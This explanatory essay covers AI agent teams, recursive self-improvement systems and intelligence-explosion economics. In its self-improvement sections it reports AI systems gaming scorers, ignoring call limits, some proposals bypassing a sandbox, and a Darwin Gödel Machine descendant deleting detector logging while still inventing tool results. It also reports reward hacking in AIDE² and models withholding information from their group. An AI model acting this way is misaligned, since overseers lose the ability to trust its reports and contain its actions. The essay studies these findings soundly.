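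They also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

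Unlike an ideal reader, a real model overlooks facts in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams can catch up when this happens. The argument also takes C as given, whereas Anthropic's subagents collected text themselves and together could read far more than fits in one context window. The argument applies best to a puzzle that supplies all the facts at the start, and much less to a search.

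### A browser built by hundreds of agents

Software falls somewhere between the two. A large program has many parts, but the parts have to work together. In January 2026, the code editor company Cursor published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026), which describes several attempts to have agents build software for days or weeks.

The first design gave all agents equal status. Each one read a shared file, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

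Other studies have found similar problems when agents work as equals. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models were told to maximise their group's revenue, and OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it.

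Cursor's next design gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, workers each completed one task without talking to other workers, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin's team also tried adding an integrator to resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

With this system, hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. People supplied the goal, the division of roles and the instructions, which took extensive experimentation. Lin gives no price, but says the agents consumed trillions of tokens. Even at DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of $0.14 per million, one trillion input tokens would cost $140,000.

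The browser partly worked. Software developer Simon Willison looked at it in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) and noted a garbled tab name, unstyled buttons on Google's homepage and a huge plus icon beside one of them. Cursor's agents also spent over three weeks moving the company's own editor from one interface framework to another. The result passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review. By contrast, Cursor had already accepted a change that made video rendering 25 times faster, and Lin credits that change to a single long-running agent.

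### A C compiler for $20,000

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, February 2026). A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

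The agents had no coordinator and sent each other no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim, and that agent chose another task. After finishing, an agent merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began with an empty context. This system resembles the locking that failed at Cursor, but each lock covered only one small task, and there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so every agent had something different to fix.

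Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one giant task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got them moving again with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were fine. If it failed, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Carlini had divided a task that the agents had not managed to divide themselves, so they could now work on different bugs.

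Carlini also supplied the outline of the design and high-quality test suites, and added an automatic check on every change when new features kept breaking old ones. Most of Carlini's effort went into this environment, and the $20,000 doesn't include that effort.

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites, but it has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke existing functions, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026)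 reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed with the code.

In both projects, a team of agents produced a large program that mostly works. Nobody gave a single agent the same budget and tests, so the projects don't show that a team was necessary.

### The missing comparison

Lyu, Yin and Zhang ran that comparison in November for *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026). They had agents build whole programs in Codex, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents, and scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see.

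On 30 randomly chosen programs from the benchmark ProgramBench, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 76.2% of the tests at an average cost of $5.69. With subagents, it passed 77.4% at $18.32. On a second benchmark, subagents raised the score from 67.7% to 70.6% and cut the time from 27 minutes to 19, but at 3.8 times the cost. Both gains are small compared with the average difference of about 7 points between two runs of the same setup on the same task. At equal cost, a single agent matched or beat an agent with subagents on both benchmarks. When the subagents used a cheaper model, the group did worse than a single agent.

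Subagents helped more on 16 programs rated hard in the benchmark, adding 8.8 points. Much of that gain came from extra checking. A single agent tended to stop as soon as its own tests passed. On a database tool called atlas, it stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while the team reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% when given one more sentence of instruction, which told it to try out the original program thoroughly before copying it.

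Newer models need less prompting of this kind. The gain from subagents on the hard programs fell to 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which works for longer before it stops. That fits the idea that better models outgrow teams, though not a fixed cut-off at 45%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.7% of tests alone on ten programs and still gained 4.7 points from subagents, almost all of it on the hard ones. (The share of tests passed is also a different measure from the share of tasks solved.)

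Lyu and colleagues then let some runs continue for hours. In the largest, agents rebuilt delta, a program that displays the differences between versions of a file. A team with up to 20 subagents worked for 8.5 hours, cost $1,201, and finished 16.2 points ahead of a single agent that worked for 20 hours and cost $260. The team was also ahead at equal cost. It spread its code over 22 files, while the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one. In long sessions, the agent also keeps reworking the same code. Restarting a single agent with an empty conversation sped it up again, and in these tests yielded about as much improvement per dollar as adding subagents.

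On solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, the team finished 20.4 points behind the single agent. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected any piece of text followed by a line break, including every line that imports other code. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they didn't expose the problem because they all used one-line programs. Two other team runs also lost to the single agent, mostly on features they never got working.

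A team of agents scored lower than a single agent at rebuilding Lua, another programming language, mainly because the team didn't connect the parts. The main agent kept the core and gave each of nine subagents one standard library. The team's libraries passed a few tests that the single agent's version failed. But of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed two of the libraries to access the core's record of which functions were running. None of the agents had built that connection, because it wasn't part of anyone's task.

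## How does this differ from recursive self-improvement?

People usually trace recursive self-improvement to an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

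The premises support one step, from the first such machine to a better one. An explosion needs many steps that don't shrink, so each new machine has to be a better designer than the last, by enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

Good gave no algorithm for this, and Ren and colleagues describe some later attempts to supply one. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite and test, but a person had to read the results and discard the unproductive rules. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, needs no human reviewer and rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will improve its performance. Such proofs are impractical for a real agent, so recent systems try a change and keep it if a test score goes up.

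### One name, several meanings

The agent that fixed the empty-list bug revised its program until the tests passed, and then the run ended. *AREX* (2026) describes a system for answering research questions and calls a loop much like this one "recursive self-improvement". The system drafts an answer and rates its confidence in it. If the rating is too low, it refines the draft or starts again. This loop improves only the answer to one question.

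If the agent also saves a note telling later runs to check how other code handles empty lists, it would count as recursively self-improving under the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies the term to a system that modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system both for later tasks and for further changes to itself. Its examples include A-MEM, which turns records of past interactions into linked notes, as well as agents that rewrite their own code and models that retrain themselves.

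Suppose next that the agent rewrites its instructions for deciding what to note. It has then changed the part that makes the changes, which Liu and colleagues require for recursive self-improvement in their survey of how agents improve. A-MEM's ordinary updates don't qualify, because the procedure for writing and linking notes stays the same.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets the strictest condition for recursive self-improvement, requiring an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that people still supply the goals.

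These definitions don't run neatly from weaker to stronger. An AI that built a slightly better successor would satisfy Anthropic's wording even if the successor were no better at making further improvements to AI. An agent that rewrote its own editing procedure and became better at editing could satisfy Liu and colleagues' definition without training a model.

### The improver

Liu and colleagues call whatever produces the changes the improver. It proposes a change, evaluates it, decides whether to keep it and puts it into effect. They write one round of improvement as

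$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

where X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback, such as failed tests or a person's comments, and I is the improver. Version k goes in and version k+1 comes out.

X can be many things, including a program, a harness or a model's weights. If the improver stays the same from round to round, this is repeated improvement, however many rounds it runs for. It becomes recursive when X is the improver itself:

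$$\mathcal{I}^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(\mathcal{I}^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

The two are hard to tell apart from a rising score. Suppose an agent fails half its tasks, and an unchanging improver removes 10% of the remaining failures each round. The failure rate falls from 50% to 45%, then 40.5%, then 36.5%. If the improver also got better, and removed 10%, then 12%, then 14%, the rate would fall to 45%, 39.6% and 34.1%. On a test of 50 tasks, the standard error at these rates is about 7 percentage points, so three rounds of scores would not show whether the improver had got better.

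Zhou and colleagues split a round into three jobs, which helps to pin down how much of an improver a system can change:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = R(\mathcal{A}_t, F(P(\mathcal{A}_t)))$$

Here A is the whole system, P generates a changed version, F collects feedback on it, and R selects what to keep. An agent may be free to rewrite its code for P while people set F and R in advance. Most of the systems below work roughly this way.

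### Four questions to ask

A system can change one or more of the following at once: its current answer, its harness, its weights, and the mechanism that improves it.

Does the change last beyond the run, as a saved tool does and a repair to a single program doesn't?

Testing whether a new improver makes later improvements better requires a controlled comparison, in which the old and new improvers start from the same system with the same budget and researchers compare what each produces. Hyperagents, a system in which an agent can also rewrite the code that proposes its changes, includes a measure of this kind. According to Liu and colleagues, the improver is frozen and given a common starting agent and a fixed number of attempts, and the measure is how much better the best successor does on a test. An agent's own score is a poor substitute because it can be an unreliable guide to how good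 the agent's descendants will be. Liu and colleagues cite HGM, another self-editing system, as evidence of this.

Any loop that keeps the highest-scoring change will also keep changes that raise the score in unintended ways. This is called reward hacking, and it is a much greater danger if the system can see or edit the code that scores it.

### "No better model" does not mean "no self-modification"

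Self-modification and model improvement are separate conditions, and all four combinations of them exist. For example, an agent can rewrite itself while its model stays the same, and engineers can train a better model without any agent modifying itself.

| | The agent doesn't modify itself | The agent modifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay the same | A company runs 100 copies, or an engineer adds a search tool | The agent rewrites its own tools or instructions |
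| Weights change | Engineers train a new model | SEAL writes material to fine-tune its own model |

SEAL, one of the systems in Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, has a model generate training material or instructions for its own update. It then uses the updated model's performance to teach the model to write better material.

Output scaling covers the whole top row, so a system whose weights never changed may still have rewritten everything else. Several research groups have built agents that do this.

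### A program applied to itself

The simplest of these systems is from 2023. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The improver I takes a scoring function u, an existing solution s and a language model L, and returns a revised solution. The first version prompts the model for several revisions, scores them and returns the best.

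The improver is itself a program, so it can also be the solution that needs improving. Its score, written û, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Each round is then

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

which is the recursive form of the update rule, with the model held fixed.

The main task was to find a hidden rule in noisy data. A program receives strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the right labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the original improver's solutions were about 61% accurate. A simple method that kept revising its best answer until its budget ran out reached 64.2%. Across five separate runs, the improver's average accuracy on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

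GPT-4 proposed using genetic algorithms, gradually reducing the model's randomness, and keeping a shortlist of the best attempts and expanding each one. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before researchers had published most such methods for language models.

Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers obtained after four rounds on five tasks it had not been optimised for.

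| Task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Finding the hidden rule without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

These results are slightly inflated because they come from an improver chosen for being good, but they are direct evidence that the rewritten program was better at improving other programs. It is less clear whether it was also better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues note that skill at one does not necessarily mean skill at the other.

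The loop depended on a capable model. With GPT-3.5, average performance declined, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Performance also declined with Mixtral, an open-weight model, though more slowly. A bad rewrite does lasting damage because it becomes the improver for the next round.

The system exploited flaws in the scoring function the researchers had written. In one early version, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and was scored at over 1,000% accuracy. When limits on the number of model calls weren't strictly enforced, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected those programs. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, 0.42% of GPT-4's appeared to bypass a sandbox, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A written warning didn't reduce either rate. Where the model's output included comments on removing the sandbox, they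 gave efficiency or something similar as the reason.

Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because it refines only the program that calls the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Earlier theorists had imagined a system that could refine every part of itself.

### Coding agents that edit their own code

STOP's improver worked on small algorithmic puzzles. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to a full coding agent with a command line, file tools and subagents. In an earlier system, ADAS, one agent edited another but was never changed itself. Robeyns and colleagues used the same agent for both roles. In each round, the best agent so far reads the records of all previous versions, chooses an improvement and makes it to a copy of its own code. The new version is then tested on a set of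 benchmarks and added to the archive.

"Best" depends on a score that combines success with cost and speed:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where p is the benchmark result from 0 to 1, c is the cost in dollars and t is the time in seconds. If the agent runs out of time, the score is halved. Solving a problem for $2 in two minutes earns 0.85. But an agent that gave up instantly at no cost would earn 0.5, while one that took 280 seconds and $8 to solve the problem would earn only 0.57. This leaves an obvious opening for gaming. There is no sign that the agent took it, since its average cost and running time changed fairly little.

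Over fifteen rounds, the agent's success rate on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 51%. Progress was uneven, with the rate falling from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13, then peaking at 53% in round 14. The agent started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it wrote itself tools for making smaller edits and for finding where code defines a name. The rounds used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for some of the reasoning, and cost about $7,000.

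The 17% baseline is low partly because each problem had a five-minute limit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge this and say that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower cost. A human-built harness for software repair scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison described earlier, so the agent may mostly have caught up with what engineers had already built. The 53% is also the best of 16 noisy scores on the same 50 problems, which exaggerates the gain.

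Scores on contest-style programming problems rose only from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on hard mathematics and science questions, the agent improved very little. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, whereas the whole agent started at an average of 76%. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and some of the reasoning aids it added may have hindered that model.

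The experiment had no control in which the original agent made all the edits, so it can't show whether the agent's new tools made it better at editing itself or whether the original agent would have found the same improvements.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did run that control. They named their system after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its proofs with coding tests. The system begins with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round, it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent produces a child by adding a feature to its own code, based on its failed attempts. The child enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

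After 80 rounds in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench Verified problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents had learned to edit files more precisely, make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose between them.

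In the control, the original agent made every edit and never adopted the improvements. Its descendants got better at first, but their gains soon tapered off, and the self-editing system did better on both benchmarks. This suggests that changes that helped the agent write code also helped it rewrite itself. In another control, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so the system could build only on its latest version. It also did worse, because one bad edit made all later progress harder. The best agent in the main SWE-bench run descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents.

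The system couldn't edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, it could change how it proposed a new version, but not how versions were judged or which ones were kept.

Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run instead of using the testing tool, so in a side experiment Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of stopping this. One descendant got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the logging that the detector relied on. It had been told to leave that logging alone, and it was still inventing tool results. Another descendant improved without gaming the detector and scored 1.67 out of 2. Gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the detector's code.

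### AIDE² and the hidden grade

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, designed its system to make gaming harder. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the system AIDE² because it has one research agent work on another.

For each task, the inner agent gets a piece of code and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to raise a score it can see. The task might be to train a model, solve an optimisation puzzle or improve another agent's harness. When the money runs out, the agent submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The inner agent's grade is its average hidden score over all tasks. The outer agent reads the grades of past versions and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Because the budget is fixed, an inner agent can't raise its grade just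 by spending more.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven were accepted, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. In two further runs, two and four rewrites were accepted.

The original agent always built on its best solution, so it tended to keep refining one idea. The final version switches between five general approaches and regularly tries a different one on its best solution. It also sends the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to about 50 times smaller on the median task, depending on the benchmark, and allows more attempts within a fixed budget. Some of the new code does nothing. For example, one rule for avoiding lucky high scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

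The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. These results are better evidence of improvement than the grade. One accepted change fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed, and a fix like that can raise the grade without making the agent better at research.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on tasks where an agent speeds up small programs for graphics processors. They put each program into a real training run to see whether the speed-up persisted. Out of 38 cases, 21 (55%) counted as reward hacking for the original agent, 15 (39%) for the production agent and 12 (32%) for the final agent, so the final agent had only three fewer than the production agent.

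Despite the paper's title, the improver in this run never changed. The production agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, made all 99 rewrites, and the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. An improved agent became the starting point for the next edit but never did the editing. Liu and colleagues make the same point and conclude that a series of better research agents doesn't by itself show that the mechanism producing them got better.

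The researchers tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and gave it the outer role, then compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to call either one better. They say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive.

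### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one larger or easier to achieve than it would otherwise have been. Among systems that keep their weights fixed, the best evidence of this is the Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment, but it shows only that self-editing beat a fixed editor over 80 rounds, not that progress sped up.

MetaRSI-v1 offers a more direct comparison, though it can update its models as well as its harness. Liu and colleagues report starting from the same system and continuing with either an updated improver or the old one. The updated improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, against 4.9 for the old one, and after five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. But the gains per round shrank in both cases, so a better improver can increase the total gain without preventing diminishing returns. The comparison also leaves out the resources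 used to update the improver.

AIDE² also found its early improvements more easily than its later ones. Two of the seven accepted rewrites came within the first six proposals. The other five took 79 more, and the last 14 proposals produced none.

One reason the gains level off is the underlying model. The self-improving coding agent added little to o3-mini's reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues say that their system is limited by the model it uses. Their best SWE-bench harness added 10 points with o3-mini, 30 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40.5 with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than 3.5 Sonnet in the original harness, so improvements to the model and to the harness can depend on each other.

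With a fixed test, improvement also slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Cambridge researchers, working with NVIDIA and Flower Labs, have developed a method meant to avoid this. Liu and colleagues warn that if the evaluators evolve too, someone still needs to check them against an independent standard. Otherwise, a rising score may only mean that the agent and its evaluator have drifted in the same direction.

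### Are these systems recursively self-improving?

The case for calling this recursive self-improvement is that the harness is part of the agent, and often an important part. In STOP, a program rewrote itself, and the new version worked better on unfamiliar tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its earlier changes to make more changes, and it outperformed a version that couldn't do this. Good's argument also doesn't require a better machine to have different weights.

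People held constant the parts of these systems that matter most for an intelligence explosion: the model, the test and the rules for what to keep. The agents also improved at a narrow range of tasks that a computer can score. One learned to edit files by line number, for example. I. J. Good, by contrast, assumed a machine that was better than people at everything. Calling these agents recursively self-improving can lead readers to expect an intelligence explosion from them.

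| System | What the loop rewrites | What people fixed | Did it get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | Model and scoring function | Yes for other programs, unclear for itself |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent, including its editing tools | Models, scoring formula and rule for choosing the best version | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent, including its editing tools | Models, benchmarks and archive rules | Probably, since a fixed editor did worse |
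| AIDE² (main run) | The inner research agent | Models, outer agent and hidden grade | Tested separately, inconclusive |

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine have the better claim to recursive self-improvement, though only of the harness. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has the right structure but lacks the evidence to qualify. The main AIDE² run is repeated improvement, although its makers call it recursive self-improvement, a term STOP's makers avoid. None of the four systems meets Anthropic's definition, because none built a new model.

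## Can output keep growing if the model stays the same?

Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 100 agents, each agent finishes five tasks a day, and half the tokens go to runs that fail. A harness that prevented every failure would raise the total from 500 tasks a day to about 1,000, and one that also completed each task in fewer steps would raise it a bit further. But a given model needs some minimum number of tokens for each task, so output has a limit as long as the model and the computers stay the same.

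Maximum output rises if someone pays for more computing power. Doubling the budget doubles the number of agents that can run, and they finish about twice the work if there are enough separate tasks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* that token prices had fallen 98% by June 2026 while companies' AI bills tripled. If both figures describe the same customers over the same period, those customers were using about 150 times as many tokens.

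This kind of growth lasts only as long as the buyer keeps paying. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that token costs were a real concern for about 60% of organisations. One firm in the article now sends alerts when monthly spending passes a threshold and plans to keep administrative staff off the most advanced models.

### Spending what the agents earn

Growth can pay for itself if agents earn more than they cost. Let K be what an owner spends on an agent business in a month, including tokens, materials and human help. Let v be the revenue from each dollar spent, and s the share of any surplus that the owner puts back into the business. Then

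$$K_{t+1} = K_t\,[1 + s(v-1)]$$

If v is 1.10 and the owner reinvests everything, $10,000 of monthly spending grows to about $31,000 after a year and $98,000 after two. This growth is exponential and requires no improvement in the model, but it lasts only as long as v stays above 1. If v is 0.90 and the owner covers none of the losses, the $10,000 shrinks to about $2,800 in a year.

The revenue from each dollar spent, v, probably falls as the business grows. The first customers are those who want the service most, and the business has to lower its prices to win later ones. If many owners do the same thing, they also bid up the price of chips and electricity. Suppose v starts at 1.10 and drops by 0.01 for every $10,000 of monthly spending. Growth then slows steadily and stops at $100,000 a month, where v reaches 1. An owner who wanted the most profit would stop at $50,000, where the monthly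 surplus peaks at $2,500.

### When the research improves the researcher

In the reinvestment example, the growth rate is constant at best. Recursive self-improvement could do more than that, because the growth rate itself could rise. Economists' standard equation for research shows when this happens:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

Here A is capability, meaning how much AI software can do with a given amount of computing power, and R is research input, meaning the effort going into improving that software. The constant k only sets the units.

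The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.8, doubling the research effort makes progress only 74% faster, because some of the extra people or agents duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, each doubling of capability lowers the growth rate by 24% if β is 0.4 and by 67% if β is 1.6.

Now suppose AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of capability is then proportional to

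$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

which rises over time if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1. These are the times each doubling of capability would take if growth starts at 10% a year and λ is 0.8:

| Doubling | λ/β = 2 (β = 0.4) | λ/β = 0.5 (β = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.1 years | 9.3 years |
| Second | 4.6 years | 16.1 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 28.1 years |
| Fourth | 2.6 years | 48.9 years |

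In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 25 years, which is impossible, so some limit outside the equation must take effect first. In the right-hand column, progress becomes very slow even though AI is improving itself the whole time. A ratio of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, as in the reinvestment example.

Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. One set of estimates, meant to allow for limits on computing power, puts the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would speed up further after AI had taken over the research.

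That range includes both columns of the table, so it does little to decide between them. The median also implies a gentler acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by only 7%.

### Does research need more chips?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and the computing power to run experiments. If AI suddenly supplied a vast amount of labour while the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

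Economists often describe such a case with a formula for constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$P = \left(\tfrac12 C^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where P is the pace of software progress, C is computing power and L is labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If it is negative, each needs the other, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Even unlimited labour can then raise the pace only to 2 raised to the power −1/ρ.

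That limit is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when ρ is −0.5, and 2 when ρ is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about 30 for a ρ of −0.2. Once progress reaches the limit, adding AI researchers no longer helps, and growth slows again as ideas get harder to find.

Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, argues that if the inputs depend on each other, software can drive an acceleration only until computing power runs short. Epoch also says it knows of no good estimate of how strong this dependence is in AI research. A thirtyfold speed-up would still be enormous, so an explosion may still be possible even if there is a ceiling.

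Critics of the formula point to the field's history. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped set off the current boom, the computing power available for experiments grew about 100 million times, while research labour at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the formula had held since 2012, with the weights equal then and ρ at −0.2, labour would now be the scarce input, not computing power, and unlimited extra chips would only about double the pace. Setting the weights equal today avoids this result, but implies that even unlimited researchers would only have roughly doubled the pace in 2012.

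The critics have a good case against extrapolating a fixed value of ρ over such huge changes, but they haven't shown that AI researchers could do without more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests, which makes sense because historical data alone can't cleanly separate the effects of research labor and chips when both were growing at once.

### The steps that don't speed up

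The same problem arises in ordinary work. Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, nine to write and one for a person to review. If agents make the writing ten times faster, it takes 0.9 hours, but the review still takes an hour. The whole job takes 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the job would be only ten times faster.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

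$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the example, review grows from a tenth of the total time to more than half, so speeding up the writing further saves less and less time. Anthropic reports that human code review has become such a bottleneck. Its staff also produce far more ideas and tools with AI than the company can pursue.

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies in what they call the "weak links" argument. Most products depend on many different tasks, and an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, producing architectural drawings instantly doesn't make concrete set faster. As machines make some tasks cheap, those tasks also shrink as a share of total spending, so further improvements to them matter less. Farming, for instance, became a much smaller part of the economy as it became vastly more productive.

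But the ceiling rises as automation spreads to more tasks. Fully automating half of a job doubles its speed. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles it, from 50 times the original speed to 100. The weak-links argument is therefore a good reason to expect modest gains while people still do many of the steps, but a weaker one when they do almost none.

Organisations can also redesign the slow steps. If people review only the riskiest fifth of the program changes, the average review time drops from 60 minutes to 12, and the whole job becomes about nine times faster instead of 5.3. This requires a reliable way to tell which changes are risky, so part of the checking moves to another verifier. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. It also gives examples of steps that no redesign will speed up much, such as learning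 what a drug does over decades of use.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Several experiments have tested whether agents running a business can earn more than they cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

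The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, with a better harness. Claudius could now browse suppliers' websites, track customers and see what it had paid for each item. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Because the models and the harness changed together, it's unclear how much each contributed, but Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes.

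Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, which helped much less. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business even more per sale. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An agent for designing merchandise worked better, partly because it had a distinct job.

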